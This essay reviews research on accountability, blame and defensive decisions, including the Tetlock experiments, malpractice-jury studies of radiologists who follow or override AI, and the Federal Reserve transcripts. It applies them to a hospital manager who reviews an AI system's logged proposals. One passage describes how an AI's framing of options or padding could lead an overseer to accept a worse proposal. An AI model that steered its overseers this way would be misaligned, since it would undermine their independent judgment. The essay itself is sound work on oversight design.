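The most obvious problem is that the manager may know the committee's views. The committee may have approved the registration rule, and staff will remember which decisions it has criticized. The model predicts that the manager will then conform, so the errors depend on what the committee prefers. If it likes the existing rule, the manager will make fewer wrong acceptances and more wrong rejections. If it has championed the AI system, the manager will make more wrong acceptances. When the committee is usually right, conforming can reduce both kinds of error, but the hospital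 then gains little from having the manager consider the argument as well.

If an AI system raises a question that nobody on the committee has discussed, the manager would at first have no known view to copy and might look for objections. But staff would learn more about what the committee wants from every published review, unless the hospital tried to conceal it. Managers might guess what their reviewers want even before the first review, as Tetlock suspected some participants did in 1983. Having several possible reviewers would make guessing harder, since a regulator and a patient's lawyer may want different things. However, Tetlock warned Beck that answering to too many audiences can leave people unable to decide.

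It is even less certain that a manager will respect the committee. Beck quotes a warning from Tetlock's own work that people who see an audience as illegitimate may assert their views more forcefully or disengage. A manager who thinks the committee knows nothing about running a ward at night could do either.

The condition about commitment may be the hardest to meet, because a conversation with an AI system has many turns. The manager may have defended the registration rule to patients for years. Even a manager with no such history may type a quick objection to the AI's first message, and then have a logged position to protect by the time the AI answers with admissions data. In the 1989 experiment, giving a few ratings was enough to make accountable participants think in simpler terms than unaccountable ones. If a typed reply has the same effect, a manager who objects too early may dismiss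 a sound argument. Agreeing too early may also lead the manager to overlook the flaw in an unsound argument.

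## Which errors accountability reduces and which it enlarges

Expecting a review may make the bed manager think harder about the AI's argument without improving the decision. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that extra effort sometimes makes judgment worse. Whether it helps depends on which error the manager would otherwise have made.

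### Lerner and Tetlock's conditions

Lerner and Tetlock list several conditions for careful, self-critical thinking. People should learn about the review before they form an opinion, and they should not know the audience's views. These two conditions come from the social contingency model. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care about accuracy and how people reach their judgments rather than a particular result.

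Even under these conditions, careful thinking corrects only some errors. Lerner and Tetlock argue that accountability reduces errors caused by too little effort or self-criticism, such as ignoring half of the relevant evidence. It can enlarge errors caused by using irrelevant information or by choosing whichever option is easiest to justify. It makes little difference when people lack the knowledge a problem requires. If the AI's case rests on a statistical mistake that the manager never learned to recognize, worrying about the committee won't help the manager notice it.

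### Errors caused by too little care

People judging a case often give too much weight to what they read first, which psychologists call a primacy effect. In a second experiment from 1983, Tetlock tested whether accountability reduces this effect. Seventy-two participants acted as jurors in a murder trial and read the evidence for and against the defendant in different orders. The early evidence had too much influence on participants who did not expect to justify their judgment, but not on those who knew before reading that they would have to. Tetlock and Boettger report that accountability also improved participants' memory of the evidence.

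Sluga notes in *Hour of Judgment* that accountability reduced the primacy effect only when participants knew about it before they began weighing the evidence. Those who found out later had probably already interpreted the second half of the case in light of the first, and expecting to be questioned could not undo that. Their results also count against the idea that accountability only makes people more guarded in what they say, since they had as much reason to be guarded as those told earlier but showed no reduction in the effect.

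Suppose the AI opens with its strongest point and mentions a weakness on page three. A bed manager who knows about the log from the start is more likely to give that weakness proper weight than one who learns about the log after reading.

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, studied 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They predicted that first impressions and ethnic stereotypes would have more influence on people under time pressure and less on people who feared that others would evaluate their judgment. Tetlock and Mellers cite this work as evidence that accountability makes people take evidence against their own hypotheses more seriously. Under this prediction, a bed manager with eleven patients waiting and a committee reading the log would rely more on first impressions because of the time pressure and less because of the review.

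Another error is over-attribution, or explaining people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. The bed manager would make this error by deciding that a patient who registered late was disorganised, when patients without a family doctor usually have to register on arrival. Tetlock tested this in 1985 by having participants read an essay about affirmative action and estimate what its writer believed. People tend to assume that the writer agrees with the essay even when they know the side was assigned. Participants who knew before reading that they would have to justify their impressions made this mistake less. Again, telling participants only afterwards did not help.

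Overconfidence means being surer than one's record warrants, such as being 90% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test and asked them to predict the same people's answers to another 16. One group answered anonymously, one knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions, and one learned this only after seeing the first 16 answers. Participants who knew from the start made more accurate predictions than the other two groups, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

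This is some of the best evidence for the hopeful prediction about persuasion records, because the researchers could check participants' predictions against the person's actual answers. A stricter threshold for accepting arguments would not produce this kind of gain. Tetlock and Kim also found that more complex thinking accounted for the improvement, at least statistically. However, every item participants saw was a real answer from the person whose other answers they had to predict, so paying attention to all of them was likely to help.

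### Irrelevant details

It is reasonable to predict high grades for a student who studies 31 hours a week. Hearing that the student also plays tennis should not change the prediction, but people who hear it tend to predict grades closer to the average. This is the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken a sound prediction.

Tetlock and Boettger tested whether accountability increases the influence of irrelevant information on people's predictions. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert and told them to answer 3.0, roughly the university's average, if they had no useful information. Some participants knew only that Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also read details that at least 80% of people in an earlier test had considered useless for predicting grades, such as that Robert was cheerful or had never dated anyone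 for longer than two months. The rest read additional relevant evidence that either supported the first fact or contradicted it, such as that a Robert who studied 31 hours a week found most courses boring.

Half the participants answered anonymously. The other half knew in advance that they would have a taped interview about the kinds of information people use to form impressions. The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0, so a higher number means a bolder prediction.

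| Information about Robert | Anonymous | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and contradicting evidence | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The irrelevant details reduced predictions by about 45% among anonymous participants and about 82% among accountable participants. Accountable participants reacted to Robert's cheerfulness and dating history almost as strongly as to evidence that contradicted the study hours.

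A second task, in which participants judged on an 11-point scale how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser, produced a similar pattern. Facts such as a skiing injury and a liking for jokes moved the average judgment closer to the midpoint, from 2.35 points away to 1.45 among anonymous participants and from 2.55 to 0.45 among accountable ones.

Accountable participants seem to have produced these results by working harder on everything they read. One thought that Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, another that cheerfulness meant superficiality, and a third that someone who played sports must have the energy to do well. General caution cannot explain the results, because accountable participants were no more moderate than the others when they knew only Robert's study hours, and they made bolder predictions when they had more supporting evidence.

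Among participants who read the irrelevant details about Robert, the accountable ones also wrote impressions with more integrative complexity, scoring 2.10 on average compared with 1.50. Higher scores went with weaker predictions (r = −.46). A committee that took this complexity as a sign of good reasoning would therefore have given the most credit to the people most misled by the irrelevant details. Complexity may not fully explain why accountable participants made weaker predictions, though. When the researchers adjusted for it, the link between accountability and weaker predictions shrank from −.36 to −.21, which was no longer significant but not negligible.

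Tetlock and Boettger also consider whether the dilution effect is an error. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that in ordinary conversation, people assume that what others tell them is relevant. If a researcher mentions Robert's dating history, participants can reasonably suppose that it matters, and expecting an interview about how they use information would make that seem even more likely. Tetlock and Boettger expected the effect to disappear if the details were too absurd to connect with the student, such as storms on Jupiter. On this interpretation, accountable participants reasoned sensibly but trusted their source too much, although the irrelevant details still made their predictions worse.

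### The option that is easiest to justify

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two heart monitors. Monitor A is cheaper and monitor B is more accurate, and the buyer slightly prefers A. A salesperson then adds monitor C, which costs the same as B but is less accurate. Nobody would choose C, and it gives the buyer no new information about A or B. But B is now clearly better than C, which makes choosing B easier to justify. The resulting shift towards B is called the attraction effect.

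If the salesperson instead adds monitor D, which is more accurate and more expensive than B, B becomes the middle option. The buyer can then defend B as a sensible balance between cost and accuracy. A shift towards B for that reason is called the compromise effect.

Itamar Simonson found in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) that the attraction and compromise effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. Simonson and Nye also reported in *The Effect of Accountability on Susceptibility to Decision Errors* (1992) that accountability strengthened the compromise effect. Much of the buyer's extra thought goes into finding a reason that others will accept, so thinking harder does not protect against these effects.

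Tetlock and Mellers add that accountability can make people avoid risk and ambiguity more or less indiscriminately. For example, people might be offered a prize for drawing a red ball from one of two bags. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People tend to choose the first bag, although they have no reason to think the second contains fewer red balls. A loss from the first bag is also easier to explain. The bed manager may likewise prefer a registration rule with familiar faults to a new rule with unknown ones, which would lead to wrong rejections.

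When an AI system writes the proposals, it also decides which options the manager compares. Suppose it proposes giving beds to whoever fell ill first, with a nurse checking each patient's account, and also offers a version without the check. The second version is plainly worse, so the manager can record a good reason for preferring the first. But that reason has no bearing on whether the first version is better than the existing rule. If it isn't, the manager may wrongly accept it while leaving a record that looks careful. This could happen without the AI intending it, for example if it lists every alternative it considered.

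### Later reviews and the limits of the evidence

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reports many desirable effects of accountability on individual decisions and behaviour across its 266 experiments. It also warns that these findings do not always carry over to public administration. According to the supplement, Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) screened 6,559 records and drew mainly on published articles and books. Journals tend to publish positive results more readily than null ones, so the benefits may look more reliable than they are.

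Most of this research was also done in settings very different from a hospital ward. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* cites figures from the same review showing that 83% of the research came from laboratories and 73% used students. The effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals. Students may be more willing to do what a researcher seems to want, and professionals have their own training and habits. An effect measured on students is therefore more likely to overstate than understate a log's effect on an experienced bed manager.

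The same paper describes an attempt to repeat Tetlock's murder-trial experiment with professionals. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence, half of them incriminating, about a chief executive suspected of mismanaging an organisation that went bankrupt, and then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100. The first two experiments involved 86 students and 77 regulatory professionals. Both groups gave too much weight to the evidence they read last, perhaps because they had no time to reflect before answering. The professionals were still much more accurate, and almost half recalled the evidence without a mistake, compared with 8% of the students.

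Accountability made no difference in those two experiments, and some participants had missed or disregarded the notice about it. A third experiment tested 85 judges and other legal professionals, some of whom were held accountable and expected to explain themselves face to face to peers and professors. These participants recalled more evidence correctly (p = .008) and made fewer mistakes (p = .027) than the others, but were no more likely to connect the arguments for and against the executive. The results suggest that accountability can help professionals too, mostly by making them more attentive, but that a line about logging at the bottom of the bed manager's screen might do nothing.

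In *An accountability account*, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) reviewed 57 workplace studies published since 1998. They found that accountability had both helpful and harmful consequences, including links to job satisfaction and to job tension. They suggest that the relationship may not be linear, so a little accountability might help where a lot would hurt.

Sluga, who surveyed the later laboratory studies, is more positive about accountability's ability to reduce bias. Researchers have tested, for example, whether accountability makes people less sensitive to how a choice is worded, or stops auditors and salespeople from bending new information to fit an early preference. Most of these studies point to benefits. But they generally used the kind of accountability that Lerner and Tetlock had identified as most promising, so they are weaker evidence about a committee whose views everyone knows.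 Some of the evidence of harm is also uncertain. Sluga mentions a failed attempt to replicate the finding that accountability makes people persist with a failing course of action.

Participants in accountability experiments usually make one decision, while the bed manager may answer the AI every day for years. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments in which people learned to make a series of judgments from several pieces of information and had to justify some of them, chosen at random. Having to justify judgments made people less confident, but it didn't change how accurate the judgments were or how people reached them. The researchers note that their procedure may have been too weak to have an effect, but a busy committee would probably also check its log at random.

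Even where accountability reduces bias, the benefit may fade. Roddel (2021), in *Does accountability always work?*, describes University of Notre Dame research in which people found it hard to keep suppressing their biases from one decision to the next. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (July 2026) noted that no earlier field experiment had tested whether accountability reduces workplace discrimination, although experts commonly recommend it for that purpose.

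### A long argument from an AI

Suppose the AI sends the bed manager three pages in favor of changing the registration rule. The last page mentions that its admissions data come from a single holiday week, when many family doctors were away. This is a serious flaw because that week may not be typical. A manager who knew before reading to expect questions is more likely to reach the last page with an open mind and notice the problem. The murder-trial experiment supports this. Noticing the problem would keep the manager from wrongly accepting the AI's argument.

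Now suppose the data are sound, but the three pages also contain a history of bed allocation, each ward's bed count and an explanation of the software. A manager who feels obliged to address every point may find significance in each. The small wards might seem to make the change risky, or the software might seem too complicated to trust. If irrelevant details affect the manager as they affected Tetlock and Boettger's participants, a good argument will seem weaker than it is, and the manager may wrongly reject it.

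Padding that looks like support can also push the manager the other way. The AI might mention that ten other hospitals have revised their admission rules, without saying what they changed. A manager who needs reasons for the log could count this in the proposal's favor, although those hospitals may have adopted the rule that the AI is arguing to abolish. Tetlock and Mellers note that accountability can make people more likely to fall for reasoning that is superficially plausible but faulty.

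Tetlock and Boettger concluded that accountable people used more information but were no better at telling which of it was useful. The benefit of a log to the bed manager therefore depends partly on how much of the AI's writing is relevant to the decision. Extra care should help the manager tell good arguments from bad ones when most of the writing is relevant, but may make this harder when most of it isn't.

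Grice observed that people in conversation assume what they are told is relevant, and this habit makes padding from an AI harder to ignore. A colleague who spends an afternoon writing three pages probably thinks each paragraph matters, so it is sensible to look for the relevance of each one. An AI system can write three pages in seconds, so the length is much weaker evidence that every detail counts, but a manager used to human colleagues may still read them the same way. It would help to ask whether the decision would change if a given detail were false. The manager could then quickly set aside ward sizes and software, and spend the time saved on the admissions data.

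## How blame produces defensive decisions

A bed manager who concludes that the registration rule is probably unfair may still refuse to change it, because nobody is likely to ask why the old rule was kept. If the manager approves a new rule and it goes wrong, anyone who checks the log will see who approved it.

### What makes a decision defensive

A decision is defensive when someone thinks one option is best but chooses another because it is easier to justify or less likely to draw blame. *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"; Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) gives the example of managers who have already settled on a plan but hire consultants to blame if it fails. An AI's logged argument could give the bed manager similar cover at almost no cost.

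A cautious manager refuses the AI's rule because she thinks the harm it might do to patients is worse than the unfairness of the present rule, while a defensive manager refuses it even though she thinks accepting it would be best for the hospital. Defensive decisions can also be reckless, as when an investor thinks a stock is overvalued but buys it because everyone else is buying.

Defensive bolstering is a way of thinking in which people gather reasons for a position they have already taken, and they may sincerely believe that position. But bolstering can follow a defensive decision. A manager might refuse a change to stay out of trouble, write down reasons for the committee, and find those reasons convincing a month later. The manager would then no longer remember the decision as defensive, which makes such decisions hard to count.

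### How common defensive decisions are

Artinger and colleagues surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They explained what a defensive decision is and asked each manager how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component". The average was 2.5. Eighty percent of the managers reported at least one, and 17% reported five or more. Such decisions were common at every level of the hierarchy.

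The researchers consider these figures conservative, because people tend to underreport such behaviour even in anonymous surveys. Managers also passed the survey invitation down the hierarchy, and those who expected embarrassing answers may not have forwarded it. However, the figures may overstate how often managers knowingly chose the worse option, because some may have counted decisions that had a defensive component but were made mostly on the merits.

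The managers' own examples suggest that people act defensively even when no formal penalty threatens them. One manager kept a senior colleague in a team to avoid a confrontation, despite expecting serious damage to the team's work. Another, under pressure from superiors, gave a job to an internal applicant over a better-qualified outside candidate. Avoiding conflict accounted for 35% of the examples and giving in to superiors for 19%. Few managers saw legal consequences as an important reason. The bed manager may therefore worry more about the ward staff who would have to work with the new rule than about the ethics committee's powers.

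Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams treated mistakes as something to learn from, and more when the first response was to look for the person responsible (r = −.31 between a constructive approach and defensive decisions). Both measures came from the same questionnaire, so the correlation doesn't show that blame caused the decisions. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of cause, from an experiment with 315 managers. They made more defensive decisions in scenarios with neither an authentic leader nor a psychologically safe team, meaning one whose members could admit mistakes without fear of punishment or embarrassment. Either one was enough to prevent the increase.

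Defensive decisions are also widespread in medicine. Artinger and colleagues cite a 2005 survey by Studdert and colleagues, in which 93% of 824 physicians said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering scans, antibiotics or surgery that patients did not need. The physicians worked in Pennsylvania, in specialties where lawsuits are common, so the figure is probably too high for doctors in general. It also doesn't measure how often doctors practise defensive medicine.

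These physicians mostly protected themselves by doing more, while the managers in the German examples often did so by leaving things as they were. The safer choice for a decision-maker depends on which error they are likely to be blamed for. A patient can sue over a missed tumor but is unlikely to sue over an unnecessary scan.

### A simple model

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how blame changes a decision. Suppose the bed manager thinks the AI's argument is sound with probability p. If the manager accepts the argument, the hospital gains G if it is sound and loses L if it is unsound. Rejecting it changes nothing for the hospital. The manager also expects blame A for accepting an unsound argument and blame R for rejecting a sound one. Both A and R depend on how likely someone is to notice the error and how badly they would treat the manager for it.

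A manager who cares about both the hospital and the blame can expect pG − (1 − p)(L + A) from accepting and −pR from refusing. Accepting is therefore the better choice for the manager when

p > (L + A) / (L + A + G + R).

The table shows this threshold when the hospital has as much to gain as to lose, with G and L both equal to 10.

| Blame the manager expects | A | R | Accepts when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
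| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mostly for wrong acceptance | 20 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Mostly for wrong rejection | 1 | 20 | 0.27 |
| Equal for both errors | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |

If the manager thinks the AI is 60% likely to be right, accepting its argument gives the hospital an expected gain of 2. But if people mostly blame wrong acceptances, as in the second row, the manager can expect −6 from accepting and only −0.6 from refusing, and so makes the defensive decision to refuse. In the third row, a manager who thinks the AI is only 40% likely to be right accepts the argument, even though the hospital can expect a loss.

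A manager who is 90% sure that the AI is right accepts in every row, so blame has the most influence when the manager is in doubt. In this model, blame does not make the manager's estimate of p more accurate. It only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, as happened with the stricter manager in the earlier example.

Equal blame leaves the threshold at 0.50 only because the hospital's possible gain and loss are equal. If G were 30 and L were 10, the manager should accept any argument whose chance of being sound is above 0.25. Adding blame of 100 for either error would raise that threshold from 0.25 to 0.46. A manager who feared both errors this much would give little weight to the stakes for patients and would mostly try to guess which side was more likely to be right.

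### Blame for changing course

People often expect more blame for making a harmful change than for keeping a harmful rule. *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994) describes a study in which people judged whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. Participants were more willing to accept the drug when its benefits were larger and the risk of side effects was smaller. They tolerated less risk when the drug was not yet for sale, and also when they expected to have to justify their judgment.

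When a new drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill. Tetlock and Boettger attribute this to two mutually reinforcing tendencies, weighing losses more heavily than gains and avoiding blame for changes that hurt an identifiable group. Patients harmed by a new drug can trace their injuries to its approval, but it is harder to say who would have lived if the drug had been available.

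The bed manager is in a similar position. Under the new rule, a patient who registered first and lost the bed would know which decision to complain about. Patients without a family doctor already lose beds under the old rule, but they may never learn why. The manager can also avoid deciding, as many participants did, for example by referring the AI's proposal to a working group. If the proposal is sound, each month of delay affects patients just as a wrong rejection would, but the manager never has to defend a refusal.

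Accountable participants who considered a risky new drug also thought about it in more integratively complex ways. Weighing both sides at length can help people decide well, but it can also give them reasons to wait.

Tetlock and Boettger are careful about calling these responses biased, since a choice that seems irrational under one ethical view can be reasonable under another. Someone may sincerely believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. In the model, that person has a larger L. With L at 30 and G at 10, the threshold is 0.75 even without blame, so refusing at p = 0.6 reflects caution rather than defensiveness. This belief alone doesn't explain why accountability made people less willing to accept risk, though accountability may have made some of them take the belief more seriously.

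Regulators may behave similarly outside the laboratory. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015) argues that the US Food and Drug Administration puts far too much emphasis on the harm it might do by approving a drug, compared with the harm of keeping a useful one off the market. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think the agency's desire to avoid blame makes this worse.

Blame can also make people stick with a change they have already made. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a skeptical board. Giving up the policy would have meant admitting a mistake to people who already doubted them. Sluga mentions a failed replication, so this result is uncertain.

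If the effect is real, it would matter most after a wrong acceptance. Suppose the bed manager approved the AI's rule last year, and the AI now presents evidence that the rule has made waiting times worse. Accepting this second argument exposes the first decision to criticism, whether or not the new argument is sound. If the manager counts that criticism as a loss of 5, and G and L are again both 10 with no other blame, the manager will accept only when p is above 0.75. The hospital could keep a bad rule because the person best placed to withdraw it would be criticized for having approved it.

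### Judges who follow or override an algorithm

The threshold also depends on how observers treat someone who had a machine's advice. The legal scholar Harry Surden has argued that judges have an incentive to follow automated risk scores. If a judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice and that person commits another crime, the judge will face criticism because the score is on record. A judge who followed the score can cite it in their defense.

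In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested whether the public assigns blame this way. American adults read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others, the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed a recommendation of probation or rejected a recommendation of prison. The judge's decision and its result were the same in every version, so any difference in blame came from the advice.

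This design measures blame for both of the overseer's errors: wrongly accepting advice to grant probation and wrongly rejecting advice to imprison. Across two pooled samples, of 923 and 1,842 people, respondents blamed a judge who followed the algorithm more than one who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. They also blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm more, by about 6%. The difference between following and overriding was not significant, and a probation officer's advice had much the same effect as the algorithm's. Respondents blamed the algorithm for a bad recommendation, but they didn't blame the judge any less.

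These effects were small, and in a third sample of 1,423 people, neither following nor overriding the algorithm made a significant difference. If the bed manager's critics think like these respondents, A and R are about equal, and the manager gets no protection from following the AI's advice or from overriding it.

Respondents differed in how they assigned blame, however. When the judge overrode the algorithm, the respondents who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted experts least. Some respondents thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had abdicated a duty to decide personally, and they blamed the judge more. One commented that judges "hold the office". The researchers warn that this second result is not very robust.

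### Doctors who disagree with AI

Experiments on medical liability have found larger differences. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two fictional malpractice cases, one about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the other about a missed chest abnormality.

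In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. When an AI system had also missed the bleeding, 50% did. When the AI had found the bleeding but the radiologist had not, nearly 75% did. Overriding a correct AI was therefore much riskier for the radiologist than agreeing with a mistaken one. In the model, R is larger than A, which gives the radiologist a reason to accept the AI's findings even when they seem doubtful.

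Participants became more lenient when the researchers told them how often the AI was wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, for example, telling participants the AI's error rate reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI "gets everything perfect", and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes.

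The way the radiologist worked also affected the verdict. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment, had 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% of participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then again with it, 53% did. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. Participants may have thought an independent first reading was more careful, but Penn State notes that the experiment did not test the reason.

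A bed manager could seek similar protection by recording a view of the rule before reading the AI's argument. But Tetlock and colleagues found that accountable people think in simpler terms once they have committed to a position. Recording a view first, which makes the manager look independent, could therefore make it harder to judge the argument fairly.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, separates advice to follow normal practice from advice to depart from it. In the study, 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. The study included physicians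 because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in malpractice cases, while American courts usually leave the verdict to a jury.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings.

| Who judged the doctor | Standard advice, accepted | Standard advice, rejected | Nonstandard advice, accepted | Nonstandard advice, rejected |
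|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

All three groups rated rejecting standard advice as less reasonable than accepting it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting its advice received similar ratings. The test could rule out only a difference of half a standard deviation or more, so a smaller difference may exist. Even the lowest average ratings were above the middle of the scale, so participants generally found every decision fairly reasonable.

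A doctor who rejects standard advice from an AI gives the same nonstandard dose as one who accepts nonstandard advice, so comparing the two shows how much the AI's support protects a doctor who departs from normal practice. That support added 0.42 points among American adults and 0.76 among German physicians, but made almost no difference among German adults. Ozer and colleagues did not find similar protection for judges.

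The registration rule is the hospital's standard practice, and the AI recommends departing from it. If the committee judged managers as these participants judged doctors, it would treat the manager about the same whether they accepted or rejected the proposal. The riskiest choice for a manager would be to abandon the rule when the AI had argued for keeping it. An AI that defends existing practice may therefore be harder to overrule than one that challenges it, even if its arguments are no better.

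### Why the results differ

Differences between the jobs in these experiments could explain much of the disagreement. The bleeding was already visible on the scan, and the AI's finding showed that it could be detected. The judge had to predict what a defendant would do, and a reasonable prediction can still turn out wrong. People also expect judges to use their own judgment, so a judge who defers to an algorithm may seem to be neglecting the job. When a radiologist checks a scan with AI, people may see that as using a better instrument.

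Blame probably also depends on how much observers trust the adviser. Jurors were more lenient after learning that the AI made mistakes, and respondents who distrusted experts blamed the judge less for overriding the algorithm. Both results suggest that people blame an overseer for rejecting advice mainly when they think the overseer should have followed it. A committee that chose the hospital's AI system and trusts it may be quicker than the general public to blame a manager who ignored it.

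Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured blame. Jurors in the radiology experiments had to side with one party, and a modest change in opinion can reverse a yes-or-no verdict. Ozer and colleagues used a 10-point scale, where the same change would look small.

Changing attitudes to AI are a less likely explanation. Ozer and colleagues did collect their data in 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and most of the medical experiments are more recent. But Tacconelli and colleagues' American results from 2023 closely matched those Tobia and colleagues published in 2021. People have gained much more experience with AI since 2023, though, so the pattern may not have lasted.

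The bed manager's case is partly like the radiologist's and partly like the judge's. The AI's claim about who registers early is like the scan because the manager could have checked it against admissions data. A manager who rejected a correct claim without checking would have little excuse. Whether having a family doctor should help someone get a bed is more like the judge's question, and observers may expect the manager to form their own view on it.

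### Expected blame and actual blame

A manager responds to the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame observers would assign. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended leniency. The judges may also have trusted the advice, but if Albright is right, they expected a reduction in blame that the public in Ozer and colleagues' experiments did not give.

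Doctors vary in how much they worry about this. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of radiologists who used AI to look for brain bleeds, 21 of 65 said they were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that this concern is justified.

Experiments on blame also leave out how often errors are discovered. Every participant learned that someone had died or suffered serious harm, and knowing about a bad outcome can make the decision look worse. An overseer also has to consider errors that nobody will notice. Suppose a finding against the bed manager would carry a penalty of 20, and the committee would reach one as often as the jurors in the brain case did. It would find against the manager for half of all wrong acceptances and three-quarters of all wrong rejections,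 so A would be 10 and R would be 15. With G and L at 10, the threshold would be 0.44, and blame would push the manager slightly towards accepting the AI's arguments.

That calculation assumes that the committee discovers every error. If it discovered every wrong acceptance but only one in ten wrong rejections, R would fall to 1.5 and the threshold would rise to 0.63. The manager would have a reason to refuse arguments that were probably sound, even though the committee judged each wrong rejection it found more harshly than a wrong acceptance.

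## What happened when real deliberations were recorded

Participants in accountability experiments usually expect to explain themselves within the hour, but a log may go unread for years. Institutions that have recorded people doing their ordinary work are better evidence of how staff respond to such a log. The closest case is the committee that sets American interest rates, whose members learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings existed and that the public would eventually read them.

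### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks all join the discussion, but only twelve of them vote at any one meeting. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over the tapes, but they kept typed transcripts.

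Most members learned this in October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect their future remarks to be published on the same terms. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that members needed to be free to test half-formed ideas. He feared that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

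The news surprised nearly everyone, so researchers can compare how the same people spoke before and after they knew about future readers. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) makes this comparison for the 19 members serving at the time, using meetings from 1989 to 1997. It examines two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members presented views of the economy they had prepared over several weeks. In the policy discussion, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others responded, with less chance to prepare.

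The researchers counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, to estimate how much each member talked about each of 40 topics. They used these estimates to calculate how broad a range of topics each member discussed, how closely those topics matched the ones colleagues discussed, and how likely the member was to be disagreeing with Greenspan's proposal.

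The economy also changed during these years, and after 1993 the staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short remarks. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with veterans in the same meetings. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so a newcomer has more to gain or lose from what they read in the transcripts. The table shows the change in the average after 1993, and then how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve. All figures are percentages of the average before 1993, and "unclear" means the change was not significant at the usual 5% level.

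| Per member | All, economic discussion | All, policy discussion | Newcomers' extra change, economic discussion | Newcomers' extra change, policy discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Unclear | +30% | Unclear | Unclear |
| Statements | Unclear | −16% | Unclear | −34% |
| Questions | Unclear | −29% | Unclear | −52% |
| Numbers | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |

In the policy discussion, members gave longer speeches, asked fewer questions and quoted more figures, as people do when they read from a script. Newcomers changed most. In the economic discussion, newcomers spent more time on data and raised a wider range of topics than veterans did, which suggests that they had prepared more. But after Greenspan made his proposal, they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and became about 3.5% more likely to go along with him.

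So the same members seem to have prepared better and argued less. A bed manager who expects a review might likewise check the admissions data before answering the AI. But the manager's exchange with the AI is more like the policy discussion, because the manager has to respond to a proposal the AI has just made.

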